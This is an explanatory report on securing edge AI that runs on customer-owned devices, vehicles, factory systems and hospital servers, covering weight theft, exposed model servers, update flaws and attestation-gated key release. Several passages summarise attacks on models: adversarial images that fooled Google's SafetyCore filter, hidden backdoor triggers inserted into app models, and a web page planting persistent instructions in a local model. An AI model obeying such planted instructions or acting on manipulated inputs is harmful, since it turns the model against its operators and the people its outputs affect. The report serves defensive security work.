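# Security of Edge AI Run by the Customer in Devices, Vehicles, Factories and Hospitals

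## What edge AI is and who runs each part of it

Edge artificial intelligence, or edge AI, is AI that runs on or near the equipment where its data originates. The AI running there performs inference, which means that a trained model takes an input, such as a photograph or a spoken sentence, and computes an output. Training, the much longer process that gives a model its weights (the numbers it has learned), usually happens centrally, and somebody then ships the finished model to the device. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government body, defines edge AI this way in guidance that took effect on 15 July 2026. The guidance bases the definition on local inference and decision-making much more than on total independence from the cloud, so a device that fetches updates from the cloud every night still counts.

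The Canadian guidance sorts edge AI into eight categories: if-then rules, which are the simplest, route planners, filters that combine uncertain sensor readings, classic machine learning, computer vision, deep neural networks, small language models, and agents that perceive, decide and act in a loop, such as drones. Their weaknesses differ. In a rule-based system, an attacker can do harm without touching any machine learning, for example by raising a safety alarm's trigger from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. A printed pattern in front of a camera can mislead a vision system that nobody has hacked. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text or other input makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. One device may combine several of these categories.

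### Four examples

Phones are the most familiar example of edge AI. Apple's current models, introduced in June 2026, include a language model with 3 billion parameters (weights) that runs on its devices and one with 20 billion that runs only on the most capable of them. The larger model is kept in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. Bigger models on servers handle the most demanding requests. On Android phones, a system service called AICore runs Google's small Gemini Nano model, which works even in airplane mode. AICore replaces the model in the background, and the owner may notice only that storage has filled up. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, the system keeps the old version for up to three days in case the new one fails.

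More is at stake when edge AI drives a car. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the Model S manual as of April 2025, describes a computer in the car that drives by running neural networks on camera images, while the person at the wheel stays responsible. New software versions arrive over the air. Some cars will also have a talking assistant in the cabin. NVIDIA, which makes chips for such assistants, wants them to run models of 7 billion parameters or more inside the car and respond in under half a second, leaving web research and complicated trip planning to the cloud.

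In a factory, the model may run beside the production line. Siemens' *AI Suite on Industrial Edge* describes circuit-board inspection in which a camera photographs each board and a model on a nearby device passes or fails it without a cloud link. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Audi brings artificial intelligence to the shopfloor with 'Edge 4 Cloud'* reports that at Audi's Neckarsulm site, AI-equipped cameras find weld spatter on car underbodies for robots to grind off, and software controllers on local servers coordinate about 100 robots in the body shop. Audi calls the server system Edge Cloud 4 Production, although the servers are local.

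The last example is a hospital server that reads scans. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security expects a hospital that uses AI to help diagnose X-rays to prioritize control over patient data, monitoring of the model and defences against manipulated images. For the factory, it stresses physical fail-safes and human override. For the carmaker, it stresses protecting updates and returning control to the driver by default. Unlike a phone, a hospital server may also have a local administrator with the credentials to everything on it.

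### Why customers run models locally

Speed is probably the strongest reason to run AI at the edge. Siemens argues that a trip to the cloud takes too long for inspection at line speed, and the delay matters even more for a car approaching a junction. The next reason is that a local model keeps working when the network fails. Data location matters most in regulated fields. Computer Weekly notes that some financial and health data may be stored only within certain jurisdictions. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, from September 2026, adds that customers can choose their own model.

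Cost is a weaker argument for edge AI. Siemens counts avoiding a charge for each data transaction as a saving, and Computer Weekly says stable workloads can cost much less to run on a firm's own premises. But it also calls short-term savings the most overestimated motive, because the customer must first buy hardware and then pay for maintenance, electricity and sometimes specialist staff.

Whether edge AI keeps personal data on the device can depend on the product. Google tells Android users that for tasks such as note summaries, their personal data never leaves the phone. The Canadian guidance warns that edge AI does not guarantee privacy, since many devices ship with cloud services switched on, and it advises organisations to look for hidden transfers to vendors. Google tells developers that its AICore service has no direct internet access and must send requests through a companion app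 with public source code, which outsiders can inspect.

Most of these systems still use the cloud for some things. The phone downloads new models, and the factory sends images of defects back to the data scientists who retrain the model. The car may send back driving data, though Tesla says it collects this only with the owner's explicit consent, which the owner can change in a settings menu. Computer Weekly considers a complete switch to edge AI unrealistic for businesses, mainly because of the work needed to deploy and maintain it across many sites.

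The Canadian guidance lists four ways that moving AI out of the data centre changes the risks. Local processing can put models and data within an attacker's reach. Offline operation can delay patches and oversight. Data may be less private, for the reason above. An autonomous system may also act before a human can intervene, which matters far more for a robot arm than for a text summary.

### Who operates each layer

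The customer does not always run the computers in its own building. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), offers to install and manage AI infrastructure in the customer's data centre through its AI Factories, with the customer supplying floor space and electricity. AWS also operates the equipment in its older Outposts racks, while the customer handles physical security, networking, cooling and power. Google likewise installs and manages hardware on customers' sites, and its Gemini models can run there.

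At the other end of the range, Google also sells an "air-gapped" appliance, which has no connection to outside networks and which the customer runs. Under Google's *Shared responsibility model*, Google supplies a tamper-resistant machine, secure software and ongoing updates to download. The customer guards the room, reviews and installs the updates, and holds administrator credentials for the operating system. Google acknowledges that the customer can therefore change security settings, break Google's own applications or block their updates.

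Phones show the same split in reverse. The owner has the device, but Apple or Google still decides almost everything about its software. Where a device is and who operates it are therefore separate questions, and who operates it usually matters more for security.

The table below gives the usual operator of each layer in three arrangements, though a contract can assign almost any layer to a different operator. Firmware is the low-level code that starts and controls the hardware. Retrieval data means documents that the system looks up and adds to the model's input. Tools are programs that the model can call, and actuators are the motors, valves and brakes that turn a command into movement.

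| Layer | Cloud service | Vendor-managed box on the customer's site | Fully customer-run system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and hardware | Cloud provider | Customer guards the site and supplies power and cooling; vendor manages the hardware | Customer |
| Firmware | Cloud provider | Vendor | Customer installs what the hardware maker issues |
| Operating system and drivers | Cloud provider; customer, if it rents a virtual machine | Vendor for the host; customer for its own virtual machines | Customer |
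| Inference software | Cloud or model provider | Vendor for its managed AI services; customer for anything else | Customer, or an integrator it hires |
| Weights | Cloud or model provider | Vendor for the models it offers; customer for its own | Customer holds and loads a copy from the model provider |
| Retrieval data and prompts | Mostly customer | Customer | Customer |
| Tools and actuators | Customer | Customer | Customer |

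The bottom two rows barely change from left to right. A firm that connects a cloud model to its door locks already answers for the locks. The middle rows are the ones that move, and among them the weights stand out, because they often belong to someone other than the party that ends up holding them. Microsoft has long told its cloud customers that in an on-premises data centre "you own the whole stack". With a proprietary model that stops being quite true: the customer runs the whole stack, and another company owns what may be the most valuable file on it. (If the provider has published the weights for anyone to download, this particular conflict disappears.)

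Industry guidance does not yet adequately cover the right-hand column. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets a sensible rule that each component should have exactly one accountable party. But its main matrix of duties runs only from finished cloud applications to rented cloud infrastructure, with no column for a customer's own equipment. It also marks every layer of rented infrastructure as both customer-owned and provider-managed, which is hard to reconcile with a single accountable party.

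### The parties and their reasons for distrust

Any edge deployment has a model provider, which builds the model and supplies its weights, and a customer, which owns or operates the equipment the model runs on. Often there is also an integrator, the device maker or contractor that combines model, software and hardware into a product. A car can involve many more parties. For cabin assistants, NVIDIA makes the chips, names Bosch and Lenovo among the firms that build platforms on them, and lists Amazon Alexa and Cerence AI among the suppliers of models and software. A carmaker puts the result into a vehicle, and a driver buys it. Each of these companies calls a different party its customer, so it is clearer to use "customer" only for whoever owns or operates the equipment.

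According to Microsoft, customers want evidence that the model's behaviour stays within bounds, model publishers want evidence that their intellectual property is safe, and integrators want to validate the supply chain.

The parties that run an edge AI system also worry about different attackers, though all of them consider the outsider, who has no authorised access and attacks through the network, a malicious document or whatever the sensors detect. Edge AI also gives outsiders more opportunity to attack the hardware physically. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) points out that cloud servers sit in hardened facilities, while edge devices in industrial plants, public spaces and remote installations are exposed to tampering and the extraction of cryptographic keys.

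Both the customer and the provider have reason to worry about an insider at the site, who already has a badge. The insider may be a maintenance technician with ten minutes alone beside the machine, or an administrator with the kind of credentials that Google provides with its appliance.

The remaining adversary is the customer, which only the provider worries about. A customer that wants to copy the weights does not need to break in, because it owns the machine, can open the case, and has as long as it likes. Most customers will never try, but a provider cannot easily tell from a distance which ones will. A maker may also treat the owner as a possible adversary for the sake of road safety. Tesla's manual forbids devices that fool the car's checks on the driver, and says the company may permanently disable the driving feature if a driver uses one. Five "strikeouts" for ignored attention warnings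 suspend the feature for a week.

For drivers, that arrangement means a company can withdraw a function from a car they have bought. Operators of essential services have a similar worry, and some fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off in a political crisis. DataCentreNews UK reports that Google says it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped version of its platform, an assurance it probably gives because buyers have asked about it. Hidden data transfers give customers another reason for suspicion. Even an honest provider can pass on a model that someone tampered with before it shipped.

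Addressing one of these two sets of fears can make the other worse. A sealed compartment that stops a hospital's administrator from copying the weights may also stop the administrator from seeing what the software inside does with patients' scans. Any control that protects one party from the other therefore needs a way to show the excluded party what is running.

### Basic security concepts

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption at rest covers stored files, so someone who steals the disk can't read them. It gives no protection once the machine has decrypted the weights into memory to compute with them. Encryption in use keeps the contents of memory encrypted as well, and the processor decrypts them only within its own protected boundary.

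A digital signature is a value that a publisher computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from that publisher and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. This check does not assess the quality of the contents, so a poisoned document can still have a valid signature.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to protect code and data from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. Running a workload inside a TEE is called confidential computing. Sen and Dasgupta caution that TEEs slow the workload down, that some attacks still extract information from them, and that many of the smallest chips lack a full version.

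A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software or its settings, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even a single bit. The machine usually computes it at startup, and someone compares it with an approved value.

Attestation lets a remote service, called a verifier, check these measurements. The hardware signs them with a key that it protects, and the verifier validates the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. A passing result identifies the software on the machine but does not establish that the software is trustworthy.

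In September 2026 Microsoft built on these tools by proposing four controls for edge AI on customers' own equipment. The first is attestation of the software environment. The second is provenance, which is evidence of where each model, dataset and program came from and how it was built. The third is mediation, in which ordinary deterministic software outside the model permits or refuses each action the model proposes. The fourth is evidence-based release, in which a machine receives weights, keys or data only after its evidence passes a check.

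## What an attacker can reach in a customer-run deployment

An edge AI system holds seven things an attacker may want: the model weights, the keys that decrypt them, credentials for other systems, the customer's data, the prompts and documents that steer the model, the channel that delivers updates, and control over physical equipment. The weights often belong to the provider and most of the rest belongs to the customer, so one break-in can harm both.

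Microsoft distinguishes two ways to steal these assets. Theft at rest means taking stored files and keys, for instance from a disk. Theft at run time means taking the decrypted contents of memory while a compromised program holds them. Encrypting the disk prevents only theft at rest.

### Weights on disk

An attacker who copies the model's weights harms the provider first. A competitor can run the copy without paying, and a malicious buyer can try to remove its safeguards. If the attacker instead alters the weights, the machine keeps working but gives some wrong answers, which harms the customer.

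On phones, copying a model often takes little more than finding the file, since apps store models in a few standard formats with recognisable markings. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from 2019 to 2025 on such attacks. In the largest study it covers, researchers searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Another team's tool, which extracts a model and gets it running again for the attacker, worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. The reviewers conclude that encryption and disguised code are not enough to stop it.

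SafetyCore is an Android service that checks images for nudity, and Google Messages relies on it to blur such images behind a warning. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), of the French company Skyld AI, found the service's model unencrypted among its downloaded files on a Pixel 6. The model's weights were in a compressed, low-precision form, but the researchers used an existing tool to recover a close approximation of the originals.

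With that copy, the researchers could calculate which tiny changes to an image would push the model towards a wrong answer. They altered three harmless pictures this way and sent them to an Android phone, where Google Messages blurred all three as possibly explicit. The attack did not require tampering with the receiving phone. Google ships the same model to every Android device, so a copy from one phone helps an attacker target all the others.

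Guyomard and colleagues showed that they could make the filter misfire on images of their choosing. This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests and falls short of their claim that attackers can bypass the filter "regardless of the input". Getting an explicit image past the filter would matter more. They state that the same method does this, but they do not show it, for ethical reasons, and they give no success rate. The test images were only 224 pixels square, and the researchers avoided JPEG compression because it would have removed part of the alteration. They also tried to reconstruct training images from the model and failed.

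### Weights in memory

*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) shows that an attacker with root privileges, meaning full administrator rights, can read model weights from memory at run time on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier. Jetson boards are small computers for robots, cameras and vehicles, and their main processor and AI accelerator share one memory. Naskar loaded the image recognisers ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 and the small language model DistilBERT-Tiny onto the board. A separate program with root privileges then recovered every byte of all three models from the shared memory, using interfaces that the system already gives administrators and without exploiting any software flaw.

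For an outsider, getting root privileges is a serious obstacle. A customer that runs its own boards usually has them already.

Naskar attacked only one board and used a newer Jetson only for timing measurements. The models were small and well known, and Naskar did not test a commercial product whose maker had tried to lock administrators out. Naskar also has a reason to stress the danger, having proposed a hardware defence against this attack that nobody has yet built in silicon. Still, the weakness comes from the shared memory rather than these particular models, so larger ones on the same board would probably be just as vulnerable.

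Theft from memory seems less dependable outside the laboratory. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the researchers who examined 200,000 apps found that methods based on memory or side channels (clues such as timing and power use) worked on the test bench but often failed on real apps. Copying stored files was much more reliable.

### What a copy makes possible

A stolen model helps attackers mislead the copies that the provider's customers run. In one study in the review, researchers converted models from real apps into a form they could analyse fully. Their attacks then succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attackers who could only send inputs and see the outputs.

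An attacker does not always need a copy of the model. One team fooled an Android malware detector 99% of the time after an average of 77 queries. Other researchers modified the apps themselves, and in 54 of 116 they inserted a hidden trigger that made the model misbehave when activated but work normally otherwise. Another team corrupted the step that prepares images for the model in about 82% of 320 apps, without changing the model. Attackers can also waste power with specially made inputs, which raised battery consumption on phone chips by 14 to 21% without reducing the model's accuracy.

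These percentages are hard to compare because the studies define success differently and may cover anywhere from ten apps to thousands. Most of the 17 attack papers concern Android phones and small models, so a hospital or factory can learn rather little from them about its own server.

The review also includes 44 papers on defences, about half of which concern protecting intellectual property. Roughly a third of the attack papers concern misleading inputs, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no defence paper that addresses them. This gap is probably smaller in the wider literature, because the reviewers searched for papers about on-device or edge AI, and much of the work on making models resist misleading inputs is not specific to any device.

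### Keys and credentials

A decryption key is much easier to steal than the file it decrypts because it is far smaller. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, while a language model can take up many gigabytes. The theft harms the provider if the key decrypts the model weights, and the customer if it decrypts the disk. If a provider encrypts every customer's copy of the model with the same key, an attacker who steals the key from one poorly secured site can decrypt any customer's copy.

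In December 2023 Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob, of the Technical University of Berlin, described how they had gained root privileges on the computer behind Tesla's Autopilot by briefly disturbing its supply voltage. They extracted program code, user data and cryptographic keys, including the unique key the device uses to identify itself to Tesla. The attack required physical access to the circuit board. An owner in a dispute with the manufacturer might also want this access, because, as the researchers pointed out, the protections they broke keep camera recordings and other sensor data from people who investigate crashes.

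Credentials for other systems, such as passwords and API keys, mostly belong to the customer. An API key is a string that lets a program use an online service and charge an account for it. Criminals now trade in stolen access to AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* reports an extreme case from the same research, in which one actor made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. These thieves targeted cloud accounts, but an edge machine that sends its harder questions to the cloud stores the same kind of credential on site.

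### Customer data, prompts and documents

Many customers run a model locally to keep their data in the building, so a leak defeats much of the purpose. The leak may also expose data about patients, drivers or employees, harming people who had no say in the arrangement.

Ollama, a popular free program for running language models on one's own hardware, had a flaw that let an attacker read parts of a running server's memory without a password. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026), a specially made model file could cause the server to read beyond the memory set aside for it and copy what it found into a new model, which the attacker could then have the server upload elsewhere. The leaked memory might contain API keys, conversations and the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model. The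 security firm Cyera found the flaw and named it Bleeding Llama. Ollama version 0.17.1 fixes it.

Stored conversations leak more simply, when services leave them open to anyone. The security firm Intruder examined about a million exposed AI services for The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) and found such chat histories. It also found more than 90 unprotected platforms for building AI agents, in government, finance and other sectors. An outsider could read and change the prompts and workflows on them, which amount to the owner's business logic.

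An attacker may be able to get retrieval data without stealing any files. If a model can search a company's documents and answers anyone who connects, an outsider can ask it for a summary of the project roadmap or for any API keys in the code. *Silent Brothers*, by the security company SentinelOne, describes this route. The evidence is that many open servers had a combination of models that suggested document search, but SentinelOne did not test whether those servers would hand over documents.

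An attacker can do lasting damage by altering prompts, sometimes even when no server faces the internet. In one Windows configuration of NVIDIA's agent software NemoClaw, a malicious web page could reach Ollama on the computer and plant instructions that persisted in the local model, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). NVIDIA patched the serious flaw in August 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

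Some systems run the first layers of a model locally and send only the intermediate results to the cloud. These results can reveal a lot about the input, though the design assumes they reveal little. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that researchers recovered recognisable images from intermediate results produced after as many as 42 layers.

### The update channel

Updates can replace software on every machine that trusts them. If an attacker compromises the update channel, the customer is harmed first, but the provider or integrator whose name is on the update also loses its customers' trust.

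Ollama's Windows updater accepted every download because the function it called to verify signatures was empty, according to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* (2026). Researchers at Striga combined this with a second flaw to plant a program that would run each time the user logged in. An attacker would first have to control the response to Ollama's update request, for example by breaking into the update servers or already having a foothold on the computer. The macOS version checked signatures properly. Striga reported the flaws to Ollama in January, and they were still unpatched in early May.

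### Authority over physical equipment

A successful attack on a system that controls physical equipment can injure people as well as cost money. The attacker can take over the software that sends commands to a motor or valve, or manipulate the model's input so that the machinery acts on a wrong output. In the Audi body shop, robots grind where a model detects weld spatter, so an attacker who controlled the model's input could partly control where they grind.

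There is much less public evidence for this kind of attack than for the others. A Tech Monitor article on edge AI describes an invented case in which a poisoned update makes hundreds of factory cameras reject good parts. SentinelOne found that over 48% of the open Ollama servers it observed advertised the ability to call tools, which may let an outsider run code or reach other systems through the model. It did not establish whether any of those tools operate machinery.

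### Servers left open to the internet

A more basic problem than theft from memory is that many customers' servers accept requests from anyone who connects. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but it has no login, so changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Ollama's own example for Docker, a common system for packaging software, opens the server to other machines, and that Docker's traffic bypasses ufw, a Linux firewall tool. An administrator who has blocked the port in ufw may therefore wrongly believe the server is closed.

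Estimates of the number of exposed AI servers vary by a factor of about 40. *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported in January on a count by SentinelOne and Censys, a company that scans the internet. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) gives figures from Mysterium VPN, which found that only 2% of the open AI endpoints it counted required a login at the web level. Cornelißen covers a scan by the security firm Rapid7.

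| Reported by | Date in 2026 | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News | May | Servers that Bleeding Llama probably affected | Over 300,000 |
| SentinelOne | January | Ollama servers seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Paganini | September | Exposed AI endpoints | 36,769 |
| Cornelißen | 10 November | Open Ollama servers in Rapid7's scan | 7,675 |

The counts probably differ mostly because they measure different things. SentinelOne counted every server that appeared during its 293 days, including the 36% it saw only once, while Rapid7 scanned on one day. SentinelOne's persistent core of about 23,000 servers is still about three times Rapid7's 7,675, which may be due to different scanning methods. The number of exposed servers is unlikely to have fallen that fast, since *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that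 exposures of AI tools in general rose by that percentage over nine months.

Not all of these servers are at the edge. SentinelOne traced 32% to the largest cloud companies and another 32% to telecom and home networks. The figures are mainly evidence of how customers look after AI they run themselves, wherever it is. They do not show how many of the servers belong to factories or hospitals.

Rapid7 found signs that outsiders had already accessed 4,209 of the 7,675 servers in its scan, or 55%. The signs were in the servers' lists of installed models, and most were odd marker names that outsiders may have left while testing whether the server would accept their commands. Some dated from June and were still there in November. On 55 servers, the names contained encoded paths to sensitive files such as password lists, though Cornelißen stresses that this does not prove the attackers obtained the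 files.

The Hacker News describes a criminal service that looks for open servers, tests the quality of their answers and resells access at a discount. In October, Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that attackers had built an AI agent to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

The software also has ordinary bugs, including some in two other widely used programs for running models, vLLM and llama.cpp. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports that a flaw in vLLM let outsiders exhaust a server's memory without logging in, until version 0.25.0 fixed it. A critical flaw in llama.cpp became public on 26 November. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) explains that an attacker could crash the server or run code on it through a component that lets other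 machines send work to the server. ThreatRoundup listed no public exploit.

Customers can miss an available fix. @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026) reports that Ollama fixed Bleeding Llama fairly quickly but did not label the release as a security update. The flaw then went months without an entry in the public catalogue that scanning tools rely on, so even a diligent administrator with a good scanner would have seen nothing wrong during that time. A customer running its own server has to notice such fixes before installing them, whereas in a cloud service the provider installs them.

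### What running locally removes

Running the model entirely on the customer's machine also rules out some attacks, because no cloud employee or subcontractor handles the prompts and nobody can intercept them on the way to a data centre.

An experiment by HD Moore, a researcher at the security firm Dragos, suggests that this has some value. Moore sent nearly 2 million requests to AI services and hid a different secret in each, such as a trackable cloud key. UA.News' *Badanie wykryło wycieki sekretów w łańcuchach usług AI*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, says the results pointed to break-ins at at least three hosting companies. Attackers reused hundreds of the planted keys, some within hours. Moore also found that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory had visited secret web addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked as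 exempt from data collection.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the large cloud companies because, as Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* explains, it involved intermediaries that pass each request to the cheapest host. Moore advises running models on one's own infrastructure where possible, and otherwise dealing directly with one large provider. A hospital that already has a contract with a major cloud company would therefore gain less from moving to its own infrastructure than a firm that buys through a reseller.

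In a cloud data centre, strangers' programs may share a processor with the customer's model, and one program can sometimes learn about another from how it uses the hardware. Running the model locally also removes those strangers' programs, but an edge device often runs software from several companies. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack on edge devices in which one program watched the shared cache, a small fast memory, to learn about a model's structure. This made a later attempt to copy the model up to 5.8 times more effective than an attempt made without that information. A phone may run many apps alongside the model, while a factory computer that runs a single model may have no other companies' software on it.

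Some software that appears to run locally also uses the cloud. Cornelißen notes that 79% of the open Ollama servers in Rapid7's scan listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud, and prompts to those models leave the customer's site. If the server is signed in to an Ollama account, a stranger who finds it might also be able to use that account.

### How much of this is new

David Maidment, a senior marketing strategist at the chip designer Arm, told Tech Monitor that 95% of edge AI security challenges are "just traditional computer-science problems done properly". Maidment sees the other 5% as protecting the model and its weights, preventing data corruption, and keeping models from different vendors apart. Arm has a commercial interest in this view because it sells processor designs with features for solving the traditional problems. Maidment gives no count to support the percentages.

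Maidment's split between a familiar 95% and a new 5% describes well how outsiders get in. A security engineer twenty years ago would have recognized a server without a login, an empty signature check and a program that reads past the end of its memory. Even the Jetson extraction depends on the long-known fact that an administrator can read a computer's memory. Maidment puts protection of weights in the new 5%, but film studios and game console makers have long faced the same problem of hiding something valuable inside a machine that someone else owns.

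The claim is weaker for attacks on what a model has learned. The altered pictures that fooled SafetyCore were valid image files that Google's software processed as designed, so Google cannot correct the error by fixing a faulty line of code. Retraining the model on such pictures helps somewhat, but according to Guyomard and colleagues, an attacker can generate countless variants, and the retraining tends to make the model worse at its task. Microsoft similarly argues that signed programs and code checks were not designed to address prompt injection in language models.

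A rough sorting of the 17 attack papers in the review puts about half in this newer group. That share is certainly too high for real incidents, because researchers publish novel attacks rather than common failures such as missing passwords. But 5% is probably too low an estimate of this group's share of the work that remains for a careful customer. Logins, patches and firewall rules deal with most of the familiar problems, but a printed pattern can still fool a camera in a factory that has all of them in place.

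## Who decides to release the model weights, keys and data

A release decision lets a particular machine have something sensitive, such as a decryption key, a password or a patient's records. A company that runs a model in its own data centre makes these decisions about its own computers. When the model runs on a customer's site, the provider has to decide about a computer it cannot see, and the customer has to decide about software it may not be able to inspect.

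The leading AI laboratories have mostly avoided the problem by keeping their weights on their own servers and selling access over the internet. NVIDIA calls this a compromise, because many customers want to process their data in an environment they control. It proposes that providers ship the model encrypted and release the key only after receiving proof of what software the customer's machine is running. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI already use its technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

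### How a machine obtains the key

Suppose a hospital buys a model for reading scans and runs it on its own server, which has a trusted execution environment (TEE). The provider does not want anyone at the hospital to copy the weights, so it uses a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key and releases it only under set conditions.

Two sources describe almost the same exchange between the server and the broker. One is Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by an AI security company and the developer of the Claude models. The other is Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, which covers a product from the security company OPAQUE. The steps are as follows:

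1. The provider encrypts the weights and sends them to the hospital. They can sit on an ordinary disk.
2. The server starts the provider's program inside the TEE. The program asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once.
3. The program creates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private key inside the TEE. The hardware then signs evidence containing the challenge, the measurement of the running program and the public key, which serves as a transport key. A graphics processor (GPU) with its own protected mode may have to supply evidence as well.
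4. A verifier, which may be part of the broker, follows a chain of certificates back to the chip's manufacturer to check that the signature comes from genuine hardware. It also checks that nobody has revoked the certificates, that the challenge is the one the broker has just issued, and that the measurement is on the approved list.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key with the transport key and sends it. If anything does not match, the server gets no key.
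6. The program recovers the decryption key inside the TEE and decrypts the weights there.

Each item in the signed evidence blocks a different attack. Without the challenge, an administrator could record evidence from a healthy machine and replay it after altering the software. Without the measurement, any program in a genuine TEE could collect the key. The transport key prevents an administrator from reading the broker's reply, which they can copy because all these messages cross the hospital's own network.

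Mistakes in the setup can undo this protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about debug mode, which lets developers look inside a TEE. If the broker releases the key to a program in debug mode, an attacker can probably decrypt the weights, even outside the TEE. They also warn about retired versions of the program. If an old version has a known flaw and its measurement is still on the approved list, an attacker can start that version, get the key and use the flaw to steal the weights.

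### The roles in RFC 9334

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has a common vocabulary for these exchanges. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues and better known as RFC 9334, defines seven roles. Its official status is informational, although people often call it a standard. It defines no message format, so two products can both follow it and still be unable to read each other's evidence.

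| Role | Task | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The hospital's server |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A service run by the provider, the hospital or a third party |
| Relying party | Uses the result to decide what to release | The provider's key broker for the weights; the hospital's records system for the scans |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip maker |
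| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The provider for its program; the server maker for the firmware |
| Verifier owner | Sets the rules for checking evidence | Whoever administers the verifier |
| Relying party owner | Sets the rules for acting on the result | The provider for the weights; the hospital for the scans |

The hospital example has two relying parties because it involves two releases. Birkholz and colleagues describe both a manufacturer that protects a machine-learning model from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves", and an organisation that gives health data only to systems whose state it has checked. The same server can produce the evidence for both releases. Another use they describe matters more in factories: dangerous equipment accepts commands only from devices whose evidence passes verification.

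Whoever holds the weights, keys or data can still refuse to release them after the verifier reports a good result. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. Before releasing weights, a model provider would likewise want to know that the server belongs to a hospital with a current contract.

The server's evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence directly to the verifier, gets back a signed result and presents that result to whoever asks. The passport model could suit the hospital, because the server could show the same result to the provider's broker and to the hospital's records system. An IETF draft proposes giving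 the relying party's role to a key broker or similar service, so that the other systems a machine talks to would not have to handle attestation.

The challenge proves only that the hardware signed the evidence after the broker sent the challenge. The measurements may date from the last startup, and the machine's state may change right after signing. Birkholz and colleagues accept that some gap between the evidence and the machine's current state will always remain, and they let each relying party decide how much to tolerate. Microsoft limits the gap by treating each release as a lease that expires unless the machine presents fresh evidence.

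### What each party controls

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a 2026 design for running proprietary models on customers' equipment, lets the model provider decide whether to release the weights. The provider sets the conditions a machine must meet, and a key-release authority applies them to each request for the key. The data owner, here the hospital, decides which data may enter the system, where the results go, and what anyone may log or keep.

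The table below condenses NVIDIA's list of seven parties. The guest image is the complete software package that runs inside the TEE, including an operating system.

| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Must not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, their encryption, guest image, key-release policy | Defining the approved workload and protecting the model | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
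| Data owner | Data rules, approved users, retention | Deciding what data may enter and what anyone may log | Unencrypted weights, model keys, model internals |
| Platform operator | Host machine, firmware updates, network, storage, monitoring | Availability and correct launch | Unencrypted weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Startup code, attestation client, measurement tools | Correct implementation and patches | Live model keys, unless it also runs a trusted key-release service |
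| Application developer | Gateway, application logic, prompt handling | Following the data owner's policy | Model keys, unencrypted weights |
| Key-release authority | Approved values, verifier policy, key-release policy, key management | Enforcing policy correctly and keeping an audit record | Administrator rights on the host or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Prompts, files and other inputs | Supplying authorised inputs | Model internals, administrative control |

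Key-release policy appears in two rows because the provider writes the conditions and the authority enforces them. A hospital that runs its own server is both data owner and platform operator. It can switch the machine off or disconnect it at any time, which NVIDIA's design is not meant to prevent, but the hospital should not be able to read the weights.

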